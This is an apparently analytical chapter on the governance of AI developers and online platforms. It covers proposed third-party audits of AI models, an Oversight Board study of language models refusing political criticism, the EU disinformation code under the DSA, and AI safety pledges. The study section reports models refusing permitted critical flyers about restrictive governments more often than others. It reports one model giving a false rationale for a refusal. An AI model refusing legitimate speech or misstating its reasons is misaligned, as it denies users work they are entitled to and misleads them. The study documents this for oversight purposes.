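Some decisions by AI companies resemble Meta's. A panel could judge a specific complaint from a user whose account the company has closed, or from a person about whom a chatbot has repeated a false accusation. The remedy for a false accusation would have to go further than removing a post, because the model can generate the same accusation again in different words.

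### Independent auditors

Auditors are better suited than a panel of judges to reviewing model releases. Amodei proposes requiring a qualified third party to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release based on the results, with safeguards against political favouritism. A public agency could do the testing, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft, or the government could authorise and inspect private testers.

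Amodei's plan would deal with several failures in the hypothetical case. Specialists would test the model before release and could report secrets to a regulator without publishing them. The plan is not self-regulation, because the power to stop the release would come from the state. Under the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by contrast, the audited companies would have set up the body that decides who is fit to audit them.

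Auditors also need to be independent of the developers they test. Amodei's essay does not settle who would choose or pay them. If each developer could pick from a list of authorised firms, a lenient firm might win more business, and the government would have to catch the leniency through its inspections.

Frazier suggests that AI companies take an easier first step by publishing their organisation charts and showing how they reach major decisions. This would at least answer his question about who at Anthropic approves a release.

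### The Board's test of language models

An outside body can also test a model's public behaviour without the developer's permission. The Oversight Board did this in March 2026 to find out whether models are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism at home. It published the results in July as *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026).

The Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, it picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. It made seven requests about every target: a protest flyer, a satirical limerick, three yes-or-no opinions, and two pieces that justified or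 satirised violence. It sent each request to every model five times, for a total of 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 produced a usable response. The Board sent them all in English from an address in Australia, so no model was responding to a user inside one of the ten places.

Software sorted the answers into refusals and compliance, and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample. The average refusal rates were:

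| Type of request | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Flyer or limerick criticising the authorities | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Material involving violence | 94% | 92% |

The gap is large but appears only in the first row. Some refusals cited local law. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand and mentioned the country's ban on insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia. Other explanations were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer about Turkey's president, saying it could not target any political figure "regardless of country", yet it produced one about Donald Trump all five times.

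The Board says it cannot identify the cause. Developers may have set such rules deliberately, or the models may have absorbed them from training data. Some of the caution may be about users' safety. When models answered that there was no good reason to protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their stated rationales mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments. Taiwan doesn't fit any simple explanation, because it protects free speech but still had the fifth-highest refusal rate for flyers and limericks.

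The study is smaller than the number of responses suggests, because it compares only ten places, which the Board selected. The Board also switched off the cloud providers' extra content filters and tested the underlying models, not the chatbots most people use. Some of its figures for individual models are inconsistent. The Board writes that Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for critical material, but a table in the same report gives that model a 25% refusal rate for Taiwan. The averages are probably more reliable.

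The study took about four months from the tests to publication, and in that time Anthropic released Fable 5, which the Board had not tested. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want*, a commentary on the results, therefore calls for continuous assessment by independent experts. The Board also asked AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models' answers, and to tell users when a law or company policy is the reason for a refusal. Meta must reply to the recommendations the Board makes in its cases, but the other five developers don't have to.

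## The EU disinformation code as a voluntary pledge, 2018 to 2024

The platforms that signed the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018 gave no outsider the power to overrule them. Each chose which commitments to accept and reported on its own compliance. Official and academic reviewers have since examined those reports in detail, so the code is a good test of what written promises achieve when nobody can enforce them.

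### How the 2018 code worked

The European Commission, the EU's executive, called for a code in April 2018 and set up a forum to write it. Major platforms and advertising associations drafted the text. People from the media, universities and civil society sat on a separate "sounding board" that could only give advice. Two days before its publication that September, the board complained that the code contained "no clear and meaningful commitments", no measurable objectives and no means of enforcement. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, quoted this opinion in 2021 and found parts of it still relevant.

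Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several trade associations signed the code on 16 October 2018. Microsoft joined in 2019 and TikTok in 2020. The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) describes 15 commitments in five areas: cutting off advertising income for disinformation, labelling political adverts, acting against fake accounts and bots, helping users judge what they read, and giving researchers data. The code defined disinformation as verifiably false or misleading information that is spread for money or to deceive the public and may cause public harm. It excluded honest reporting errors, satire and openly partisan commentary.

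The platforms accepted all 15 commitments, except for Twitter, which declined two. One was to invest in helping users assess news that might be false, and the other was to invest in ranking authoritative information more highly.

Each signatory had to report on itself once a year. The signatories had also promised to hire an outside organisation to review these reports, but they never did. According to the European Court of Auditors, they had no common representative and found it difficult to agree on who should do the review and how. The only penalty for breaking the code was expulsion by the other signatories. In terms of the five-firm example, both the chance of being caught and the penalty were very low.

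### What the official reviews found

The Commission put some pressure on the platforms from outside the code. Before the European Parliament elections of May 2019, it had Facebook, Google and Twitter report monthly on advertising, political adverts and fake accounts. The platforms did more in these areas than in helping users and researchers, which the Commission monitored less closely. The monitoring probably helped, although the platforms may also have found these areas easier.

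Platforms made the clearest progress on political advertising. *Cracking the Code*, an independent evaluation (Colliver, 2020), reached the same conclusion. For the first time in the EU, platforms labelled political adverts and put them in searchable public archives. Outsiders could now learn, for example, that advertisers had paid about €31.5 million for the about 444,000 political adverts Facebook showed in the EU between March and September 2019. But the archives had gaps, and Facebook's label showing who had paid for an advert disappeared when a user shared it.

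Through their European association, national media regulators helped the Commission monitor the code. The association's report, ERGA (2020), criticised the platforms for mostly giving EU-wide totals, which did not show a regulator what they had done in its own country. Nobody could independently verify the figures either. The commitments were also so general that a company could carry them out only partly, or not at all.

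The Commission reached similar conclusions. The platforms had promised to define "issue-based advertising", meaning adverts on subjects such as health or the environment, but only Facebook did so. Some of the most impressive figures were not specific to Europe. For example, the 2.19 billion fake accounts that Facebook disabled in the first three months of 2019 were a worldwide total. Researchers' access to data was "episodic and arbitrary".

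The ECA mainly objected that the platforms reported their actions without showing the effects. Facebook put warnings on 4.1 million pieces of content about COVID-19 in the EU in July 2020 and on 4.6 million in August. Facebook may have become better at finding misinformation, or there may have been more of it. Google and Microsoft each reported stopping more than a million adverts related to the pandemic, while Twitter said it had found no promoted tweets containing misinformation. The ECA considered such figures "of limited use" without a baseline or any means of checking them. It also observed that none of the earlier evaluations had led to a change in the code.

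### The 2022 repairs

In May 2021 the European Commission (2021) published guidance on how to strengthen the code. The signatories then rewrote it with a much wider group, including fact-checkers and campaign organisations, and 34 signatories presented the new version on 16 June 2022. The Commission counts 44 commitments and 128 measures in the new version. For most measures, signatories must answer written questions, report numerical indicators, or both.

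Most of the changes correspond to a fault that the reviewers had found:

| Fault in the 2018 code | Repair in 2022 | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vague commitments | 128 measures, most with set questions or indicators | Signatories still chose what to accept, though they had to explain refusals |
| Reports in different formats | A common template and a public website, the Transparency Centre | Companies calculated many figures in their own way |
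| Totals for the whole EU | Figures for each country | Companies left out many of them in the first reports |
| No measure of the code's effect | "Structural indicators", due within nine months | A limited pilot appeared after 15 months |
| No body to keep the code up to date | A permanent task force of signatories, regulators and researchers, chaired by the Commission | Outsiders could not judge what it achieved without its minutes |
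| Few signatories | More companies, and new kinds of organisation | Any signatory could leave by notifying the task force |
| No penalty short of expulsion | None within the code itself | The code became part of the DSA framework only in 2025 |

The Commission said that the code as a whole met its expectations, but that it did not endorse the text and that signatories were responsible for making their commitments work.

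### Following the money

A site can make money from disinformation by publishing a false story that attracts readers, because an advertising network pays the site to show them adverts. In 2018 the platforms promised to disrupt this income, for instance by acting against accounts and sites that misrepresent who they are.

For the year to August 2019, Google reported 314,288 actions against EU-based Google Ads accounts that had broken its misrepresentation policy. If the figure is accurate, Google enforced the policy often, but it is much harder to tell how many of these actions concerned disinformation. The Commission pointed out that some of the policies in the platforms' reports dealt with ordinary commercial deception, so many of the advertisers may only have exaggerated what a product could do.

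Closing a Google Ads account does not necessarily reduce a disinformation site's income, because the account belongs to someone who buys advertising, while the site earns money by selling space for it. The Commission criticised the platforms' reports for failing to separate advertisers from sites that sell advertising space.

The number of actions also does not show how much advertising money disinformation sites still received. Suppose an advertising network serves 1,000 of these sites, and the ten largest earn 80% of the money. The network could drop 900 of the smaller sites and report 900 actions, but the remaining sites would still receive more than 80% of the money. In 2020 the Commission cited research by civil society groups suggesting that advertising on disinformation sites continued "unabated".

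The 2022 version is more precise. In its first commitment, companies involved in placing adverts promise to "defund the dissemination of disinformation". Under Measure 1.1, those that sell advertising must publish and enforce policies that keep adverts away from disinformation. They must describe these policies and report how many times they enforced each one, by country or language. The signatories reissued the full text almost unchanged in 2025 as *The Code*.

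A reader of a complete report could therefore see whether a company enforced its policy in Slovakia as well as in Spain, which was impossible with Google's earlier figure. But the indicator still counts only the company's actions. The signatories evidently saw this problem, because in the same measure they promised to develop a method for reporting how much advertising supports disinformation sources. If that figure were recorded the same way every year, a reader could begin to judge whether this support was declining.

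### Grading the platforms' reports

Mündges and Park's *But did they really?* (2024) assessed the first reports that five technology companies published under the 2022 code. The reports came out in early 2023 and ran to 859 pages. Two people independently compared each company's answers with what the measures required, and the lead authors settled any disagreements. A poor answer scored 1, an adequate one 2 and a good one 3.

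| Company | Measures missing some written information | Measures missing some figures | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44% | 53% | 2.1 |
| TikTok | 43% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Meta | 52% | 65% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 54% | 59% | 1.9 |
| Twitter | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

Twitter left many sections of its report empty and withdrew from the code in May 2023. The other four were about equal, and adequate, but each omitted some or all of the figures for at least half of the measures that required them.

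Some answers did not address the question. Asked about teaching users to think critically about media, Instagram described a campaign on privacy settings and screen time. Other answers gave figures that were hard to believe. TikTok put fake accounts at 0.0067% of its monthly active users, or about one in 15,000, while Meta's estimate for its own platforms was around 5%, or one in 20. The two companies may have counted different things, in which case the common indicator is not much use for comparing them.

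Political advertising had the best average score, 2.2, but three of the five companies had opted out of most of the measures on the grounds that they banned political adverts. Mündges and Park did not test the bans, and they cite earlier research that found TikTok's enforcement of its ban inadequate. Measures on advertising income averaged 1.9, and at least some figures were missing for 64% of the measures that called for them. Data for researchers came last with 1.6. The Commission and ERGA had both criticised the platforms on this in 2020, and a more detailed text had not solved the problem.

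Judging whether an answer is adequate is partly subjective, and the grades cover only the companies' first attempts at a long new template. The study does not include the second set of reports, which the companies delivered in September 2023 with "more stable data", according to Pingen (2023), in *Signatories and Commission Assess Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation*. Mündges and Park also graded only the reporting, so a company could get a low grade for good work it described badly, or a high grade for a full and clear account of measures that achieve nothing.

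### Searching for disinformation

Measuring the code's effect on disinformation requires examining the platforms themselves. The signatories had promised indicators of this kind but could not produce comparable data of their own, so Meta, YouTube, TikTok and LinkedIn hired TrustLab, a company that monitors harmful content.

TrustLab (2023), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence and Sources of Disinformation*, began with false claims that fact-checkers and other trusted sources had already identified in Poland, Slovakia and Spain. In each of three rounds, analysts turned 40 claims per country into search terms. They entered these on six platforms through newly created accounts and collected up to five posts per search, 6,155 different posts in all. Analysts then judged whether each post contained misinformation or disinformation. TrustLab calls the share that did "discoverability":

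| Platform | All three countries | Poland | Slovakia | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 42.8% | 48.6% | 43.6% | 36.7% |
| Facebook | 31.3% | 30.6% | 50.2% | 18.8% |
| Instagram | 24.0% | 30.8% | 8.2% | 22.8% |
| TikTok | 19.9% | 18.2% | 14.9% | 26.6% |
| LinkedIn | 9.2% | 10.9% | 14.3% | 7.5% |
| YouTube | 8.2% | 12.8% | 4.2% | 7.6% |

The gap between Twitter and YouTube is large and appears in every country, so it is probably real. The ranking of the platforms between them is less certain. Facebook did worse than Twitter in Slovakia but about half as badly as Twitter in Spain, and the Slovak figure for LinkedIn rests on only 35 posts.

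TrustLab's 43% figure for Twitter is the share of false posts among search results on particular topics, not among all posts. If a platform had 10,000 posts, of which 100 were about vaccines and 40 of those were false, a search for vaccines would return 40% misinformation, although it would make up only 0.4% of the platform. EUbusiness' headline *Twitter has largest ratio of disinformation posts, says EU* (2023) does not mention that the ratio applies only to search results. Mündges and Park add that people mostly come across posts in a personalised feed, which TrustLab did not study.

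TrustLab's *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence of Misinformation and Sources of Disinformation* (2024) repeated the exercise a year later, around the European elections, with 18,385 posts. It added France and no longer covered X (formerly Twitter). Facebook had the highest discoverability of the five remaining platforms, and YouTube again had the lowest. About 95% of the posts TrustLab judged to be misinformation carried no warning label, fact-check link or other visible sign of action by the platform.

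That is a striking result for companies that had promised to label fact-checked content, but it does not mean that they ignored 95% of all misinformation. TrustLab's searches could not find posts that a platform had already deleted or show whether it had reduced a post's reach. Some of the posts may also have repeated claims in a form that no fact-checker had reviewed. Even so, people who searched for these subjects would rarely have seen a warning.

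The two studies cannot show whether disinformation rose or fell. For example, TrustLab classed 8–9% of the Facebook accounts in its first sample as "disinformation actors" and 12% in its second, but it added a country and changed the criteria between the two. There is also no comparable measurement from before 2018, and no similar group of countries without the code.

A consultancy working for the Commission had proposed a better method in 2020. It would have used a representative panel in each EU country and, with the members' consent, recorded how often they came across known disinformation sites and through which platforms. Repeating this over several years would have shown a trend in what people see, but would not have separated the code's effect from that of a war, an election or a change in a platform's ownership.

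### Did the code help or delay the law?

The same consultancy's *Study for the assessment of the implementation of the Code of Practice* (2020), a report for the European Commission, concluded that the code had created a common framework and should not be abandoned. That seems fair. By 2023 the reporting template listed 12 manipulation tactics, such as buying fake followers, and every platform could report on them under the same headings. Outsiders can therefore see when a company has left out a figure, whereas they cannot see what members share through the Frontier Model Forum.

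The code also served as an early model for legislation. The platforms built archives of political adverts under the 2018 version, and the DSA now requires very large online platforms to keep public archives of advertising. The platforms also promised to give researchers access to data, which the DSA made a legal duty. Their poor record on that promise gave lawmakers a good reason to do so, and the Commission said in 2020 that its findings should inform its work on the DSA.

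Critics reply that Europe spent years relying on voluntary promises when it needed binding rules. Almost five years passed between the first signatures and August 2023, when the DSA's duties began to apply to the largest platforms. Two months earlier, the Commission's vice-president, Věra Jourová, complained that progress was "too slow on crucial aspects", Pingen reports. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a non-profit that studies disinformation, argues that the code risked wasting political capital and campaigners' time that were needed for enforcing the DSA. It also objects that the signatories never defined success. If a platform reports stopping ten harmful incidents, for example, it is hard to judge the result without knowing whether ten or a hundred would otherwise have occurred.

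The reviews strongly support the objection about success, but the claim that the code delayed legislation is harder to prove. A law of the DSA's size takes years anyway, and the EU could hardly have banned false statements outright without violating freedom of expression, so it is unclear what stricter law it would have passed in 2018. EU DisinfoLab's argument about wasted effort is plausible, but the organization gives no estimate of how much enforcement the code displaced.

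The signatories were slow to fix the code. The sounding board had given them a list of the code's faults before they signed it in 2018, and the regulators and the Commission had provided their own lists by September 2020. The signatories presented a new text in June 2022, after the Commission had told them what it expected and four months before the EU adopted the Digital Services Act.

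## The disinformation code under the Digital Services Act

Since 1 July 2025, the largest signatories of the disinformation code have had to pay an outside auditor to check every year whether they are keeping their commitments. Signing is still voluntary, and the European Commission cannot fine a platform merely for breaking a commitment. Before the change took effect, the big technology companies withdrew almost a third of their commitments.

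### From a voluntary promise to a fine

A video platform with 60 million monthly users in the EU is a very large online platform under the DSA, so Article 34 requires it to assess the systemic risks its service creates, including harm to elections and public debate. If it finds that false claims about how to vote could spread widely in the week before an election, Article 35 requires it to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against that risk. The platform largely chooses the measures itself, and the options listed in Article 35 include cooperating with other companies through a code of conduct.

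Under Article 45, the Commission can invite platforms, public authorities and civil society groups to draw up a code. The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, then assess whether the code meets the Act's aims. Once they endorse it, the Commission can use it as a benchmark for Article 35 and compare the platform's election measures with those in the code. A platform that keeps its commitments has a good argument that it is reducing the risk, but this isn't proof, because under Recital 104 taking part in a code "should not in itself presume compliance".

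Under Article 37, an independent auditor examines the platform at least once a year, at the platform's expense. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the Act and any commitments it has made under a code, and issues a positive, positive with comments, or negative opinion on each. After a negative opinion, the platform has a month to act on the auditor's recommendations and report to the Commission.

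An auditor may find that a platform promised to work with fact-checkers and did not, but breaking the code is not itself an infringement of the DSA, as LexBlog explains. If signatories systematically fail to comply with the code, Article 45 lets the Commission and the Board "invite" them to take the necessary action. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to show that the platform broke the Act, for instance by doing too little about the election risk under Article 35. The auditor's negative opinion would be useful evidence. The fine could reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or €6 billion for a company with sales of €100 billion.

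The consequences of refusing to sign are less certain. Recital 104 allows the Commission to consider a refusal "without proper explanations" when it decides whether a platform has infringed the Act. Interface's legal analysis, *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025), goes further and argues that platforms outside a code must prove they meet equivalent standards. The Commission might well argue that in a case, but the recital's wording is weaker, and recitals help interpret a law without creating duties.

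Twitter, now X, partly tested the consequences of leaving the code when it withdrew in 2023. The Commission's Věra Jourová warned at the time that regulators would examine the company's compliance with EU law "vigorously and urgently". According to Interface, treating the departure as a breach had produced no result by November 2025. The Commission fined X €120 million that December, but for poor advertising transparency and a misleading verification badge.

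### What the companies dropped in January 2025

The signatories themselves asked for the conversion, requesting an assessment of the code in October 2024, according to *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* (Hermanns, 2025). On 22 January 2025 the Commission published new lists of the commitments each platform was willing to make.

Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit that has also signed the code, compared these with the lists from 2022. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* gives the number of measures each service accepted, out of a possible 132:

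| Service | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Advertising | 49 | 21 | −57% |
| Bing Search | 75 | 33 | −56% |
| LinkedIn (Microsoft) | 99 | 47 | −53% |
| Google Advertising | 69 | 42 | −39% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| YouTube (Google) | 77 | 58 | −25% |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | −21% |
| Instagram (Meta) | 113 | 96 | −15% |
| Facebook (Meta) | 112 | 96 | −14% |
| WhatsApp (Meta) | 33 | 30 | −9% |
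| Messenger (Meta) | 34 | 31 | −9% |

Together, the 11 services cut the number of measures they accepted from 845 to 581, a 31% drop. Microsoft's total fell by 55% across its three services, TikTok's by 37%, Google's by 28% and Meta's by 13%.

The overall figure understates the change because it includes measures for administering the code, which cover attending its task force, maintaining its website and filing reports. The companies kept most of these. On other subjects, such as advertising, fake accounts and fact-checking, the average service accepted 44.5 measures in 2022 and 24.8 in 2025, a fall of 44%. More than half of the measures it still accepted in 2025 were administrative.

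The largest fall, 64%, was in fact-checking. Google withdrew YouTube and Search from every fact-checking measure, arguing that these were not "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" ways for those services to reduce the risk. It said it had other tools to help users judge what they read, but did not name them in the document.

Microsoft's explanation for LinkedIn is harder to accept. Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice* quotes LinkedIn as saying that fact-checking "as described in the Code" was out of proportion to its risk profile. Yet LinkedIn's 2024 risk assessment had rated election misinformation as likely, critical in severity and a high risk overall, and had listed work with external fact-checkers among its remedies. Even if LinkedIn objected only to the code's particular measures, it was relying on fact-checkers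 to satisfy the law while declining to make any promise about them.

TikTok offered to keep certain fact-checking measures only if other signatories with similar services did the same. This condition is an explicit case of the free-rider problem from the five-firm example. Meta kept nearly all of its fact-checking commitments for Facebook and Instagram, despite its announcement about American fact-checking two weeks earlier. It said it would continue to assess whether that chapter of the code should apply to it.

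Google, Microsoft and TikTok also dropped every measure on political advertising, because Microsoft and TikTok ban such adverts and Google was about to ban them in the EU. Democracy Reporting International replies that companies have to enforce a ban and should report on how they do it. It had found political actors getting around TikTok's ban during elections in Romania. TikTok said it would try to keep publishing enforcement figures. Political advertising explains only about a fifth of the total decline.

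Some of the withdrawals may have mattered less than they seem. All the platforms dropped a commitment to fund and cooperate with an independent body that would vet researchers seeking data. In July 2025 the Commission adopted rules that give qualified researchers a legal route to non-public data, so the DSA now serves part of that commitment's purpose.

### Recognition and the first reports

The Commission and the Board endorsed the code on 13 February 2025, three weeks after the new lists came out. They asked the signatories to develop their rapid response system for elections and crises. They also asked them to put the "structural indicators" into practice, which means they endorsed the code before anyone had a working measure of whether it reduced disinformation.

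On 24 March 2026 the platforms published their first reports since the conversion, covering July to December 2025. The European Commission announced the reports in *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), calling the code a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for companies that keep its commitments.

Platforms have continued to report broad totals since the conversion. The summary of Google's *Report March 2026* (2026) highlights more than 10 billion pieces of content that carry Google's watermark for AI-generated content, but gives no EU share. TikTok also reported a broad total in its 2026 risk assessment under the DSA itself. It had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear how many such videos the platform carried.

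The code at least still brings platforms and civil society groups together. In October 2026 the French climate group QuotaClimat joined at the Commission's invitation. Torrente (2026), in *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*, writes for the group that many civil society organisations have no other way to deal directly with the large platforms. Signatories hold two plenary meetings a year and have working groups on monitoring, elections and rapid response. EU DisinfoLab was more pessimistic in July, noting that the code had not come up at the Board's most recent meeting.

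### Audits and enforcement up to December 2026

The 2025–26 audit cycle was the first in which auditors had to cover the disinformation code, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Platforms were still publishing that cycle's results on 1 December, when Scott and Jahangir (2026) surveyed them in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Child safety and generative AI head their list of themes. It is too early to say how the signatories performed on the code.

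Earlier audits give some reason for caution. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reviewed all 19 reports from the first cycle and found that auditors mostly checked procedure, such as whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a remedy. Only X received a negative opinion on Articles 34 and 35. Compact reports that negative opinions across all duties fell from 11% in the first cycle to 6% in the second. Platforms may have improved, but procedural audits would also produce better results once companies learned which documents to prepare.

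If auditors treat the code the same way, they will confirm that a company has a policy on advertising next to disinformation and has filled in the template, without finding out whether disinformation sites earn less.

A negative audit opinion does not force a company to change either. Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, has rated it non-compliant on protecting minors two years running, and in its latest risk assessment Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site. In terms of the five-firm example, the audit raises the chance of detection, but the Commission has to impose the penalty.

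The Commission has begun to impose penalties, fining the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products, and its rival Temu €200 million. Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about e-commerce instead of examining its own service, according to Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

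On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam adverts. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a risk that Meta had identified but that stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four annual assessments.

None of these cases rests on a broken commitment under the disinformation code, but they are still relevant to it. The Commission is judging the substance of companies' risk assessments and remedies, and the code is a benchmark for those remedies. A signatory that ignores its promises now has more reason to worry than it did in 2018, though enforcement is slow. The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding.

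### The hate speech code

The EU's code on illegal hate speech went through the same conversion with much less resistance. Platforms first agreed to it in 2016, and the Commission and the Board endorsed a revised version on 20 January 2025, two days before the Commission published the reduced disinformation commitments. Its 12 signatories, seven of them very large platforms, include Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, LinkedIn and TikTok, as well as X, which had left the disinformation code.

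Its central, easily tested promise is that signatories will review at least half of the notices they receive from approved monitoring organisations within 24 hours. In late 2025 these organisations ran what the Commission calls a "mystery shopping" exercise, reporting suspected hate speech and timing the responses. The five platforms that received relevant notices met the target, according to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026).

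The result is modest, since a platform can pass while leaving almost half of the notices for later. Every platform except X also considered a significant share of the cases disputed or mistaken, often apparently because the monitors had used the wrong reporting channel. The Commission changed the method so much that nobody can compare the result with earlier rounds to see whether conversion made a difference.

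Five of the seven very large signatories included the disinformation code in their 2025 audits. TikTok had not yet done so, and X did not report on individual commitments.

Companies risked less by accepting the hate speech code than the disinformation code, because it covers content that is already illegal, they have to deal with valid notices anyway, and its main target is low and clear. Much disinformation is lawful, fact-checkers cost money, and any action against false political claims will anger somebody. The prospect of an audit may have driven companies away where the commitments were expensive or contentious, but it was not enough to do so by itself.

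### Did the law strengthen the code or shrink it?

The conversion may have saved the code, because the law now makes the platforms pay for the outside review they never arranged themselves. Or it may have led the companies to promise less, since they trimmed their commitments just before anyone was due to check them.

The companies' own statements partly support the second reading. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it dropped commitments on media literacy and safe design, and complained that such terms were too vague. Microsoft Advertising dropped a measure that would have let third parties audit its reports. Democracy Reporting International considers the fear of audits a weak excuse, because the code's measures are usually more specific than the Act's and should be easier to audit. That is true, but breaches of a specific commitment are also easier to see, so a cautious legal department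 might prefer the Act's vaguer duty.

An example shows how the same law could produce either outcome. Suppose a fact-checking promise earns a company goodwill worth 3 and costs 5 to keep. Breaking the promise has no consequences before conversion but brings an expected penalty of 6 afterward.

| Company's choice | Before conversion | After, if refusal is free | After, if refusal costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
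| Sign and keep the promise | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Sign and break the promise | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Do not sign | 0 | 0 | −3 |

Before the code's conversion, the company does best by signing and doing nothing. Afterwards, it drops the promise if refusing doesn't lower its payoff, and keeps it if refusing would lower its payoff by more than 2. The outcome therefore depends on how the Commission treats companies that decline. So far the Commission has given them little reason to worry, since it endorsed the code with all the January withdrawals in place.

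The withdrawals may have had causes other than the code's legal weight. The figures compare 2022 with 2025, and a company could have lost interest in fact-checking at any time in between. US opposition to the DSA was also growing, and Interface suggests that some companies withdrew to please the new administration.

It is also unclear how much the companies' conduct changed. A European network of fact-checkers concluded in December 2024 that most platforms could not show that they were carrying out their fact-checking commitments effectively. If a company was already doing little, dropping the commitment made its public position more accurate and left users no worse off. But many fact-checking organisations depend on money from the platforms, so the loss would be serious if companies also stopped funding them.

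By December 2026 there was strong evidence that platforms had cut back their commitments, but almost none that their conduct had improved. Interface found in November 2025 that nobody could yet tell whether such codes changed platforms' behaviour. The audits alone will not settle this, because auditors check only the commitments a company is still signed up to. If LinkedIn fulfilled all 47 of its measures and Facebook fulfilled 86 of its 96, LinkedIn would have the cleaner audit even though Facebook had carried out more measures.

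Researchers would need to look separately at the promises companies dropped and the ones they kept. For the dropped promises, they could compare what each company paid fact-checkers in the EU and how many fact-checks its users saw before and after January 2025. A sharp fall at Google and LinkedIn but not at Meta would mean that the companies that withdrew had also cut back on fact-checking. If the figures stayed the same, the withdrawals changed only the companies' written commitments.

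*Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), by EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, provides a baseline for the promises companies kept. It assessed the platforms' actions in the first half of 2024 and found a "clear gap" between the commitments and the verifiable evidence for them, as Euronews (2025) reported. If the same assessment of the March 2026 reports found a smaller gap, that would favour the rescue reading, especially if searches like TrustLab's also found fewer unlabelled false posts.

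Companies' reactions to their first negative audit opinions will also be informative. Signatories may leave the code at any time, so a company that receives a negative opinion on a commitment can either fix its practice or drop the commitment before the next audit.

Meta may offer the best comparison, because its retreat from professional fact-checking began outside the EU. If it keeps paying fact-checkers in the EU for years after stopping elsewhere, European law is the most likely reason. Even then, Meta might be responding to Article 35, which would bind it whether or not it had signed the code.

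## Safety pledges and codes for AI developers

Platforms took seven years to move from a voluntary disinformation code to one with legal backing, and AI developers made a similar move in two. In July 2023, seven developers made unenforceable safety promises to the White House. In July 2025, a group of independent experts completed an EU code that developers can use to show they are complying with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Between those dates, companies signed two international pledges, while some developers loosened or abandoned promises they had made on their own.

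### The White House, Munich and Seoul pledges

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the White House pledge. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies made eight commitments, including to test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect their models' weights from theft, and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as climate change.

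The July text covered only models more powerful than any then available. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor the commitments or tell the public how companies were carrying them out.

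Twenty companies signed the second pledge at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. It dealt with deceptive AI content in that year's elections, such as a fake recording of a candidate. The signatories included AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and platforms such as Meta, TikTok and X. They promised to work on tools for detecting and labelling such content and to respond to it appropriately, but they did not promise to remove it. X signed nine months after leaving the EU disinformation code, which suggests the pledge required rather little.

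The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies signed at first, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. About a dozen of the 20 had published a framework by spring 2025.

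That last promise is stronger than anything in the 2018 disinformation code. But each company set its own thresholds and judged whether its own models had crossed them. Like the other two pledges, the Seoul text included no outside checks or penalties, so a company that missed the deadline risked only bad publicity.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 White House signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Two people separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

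| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

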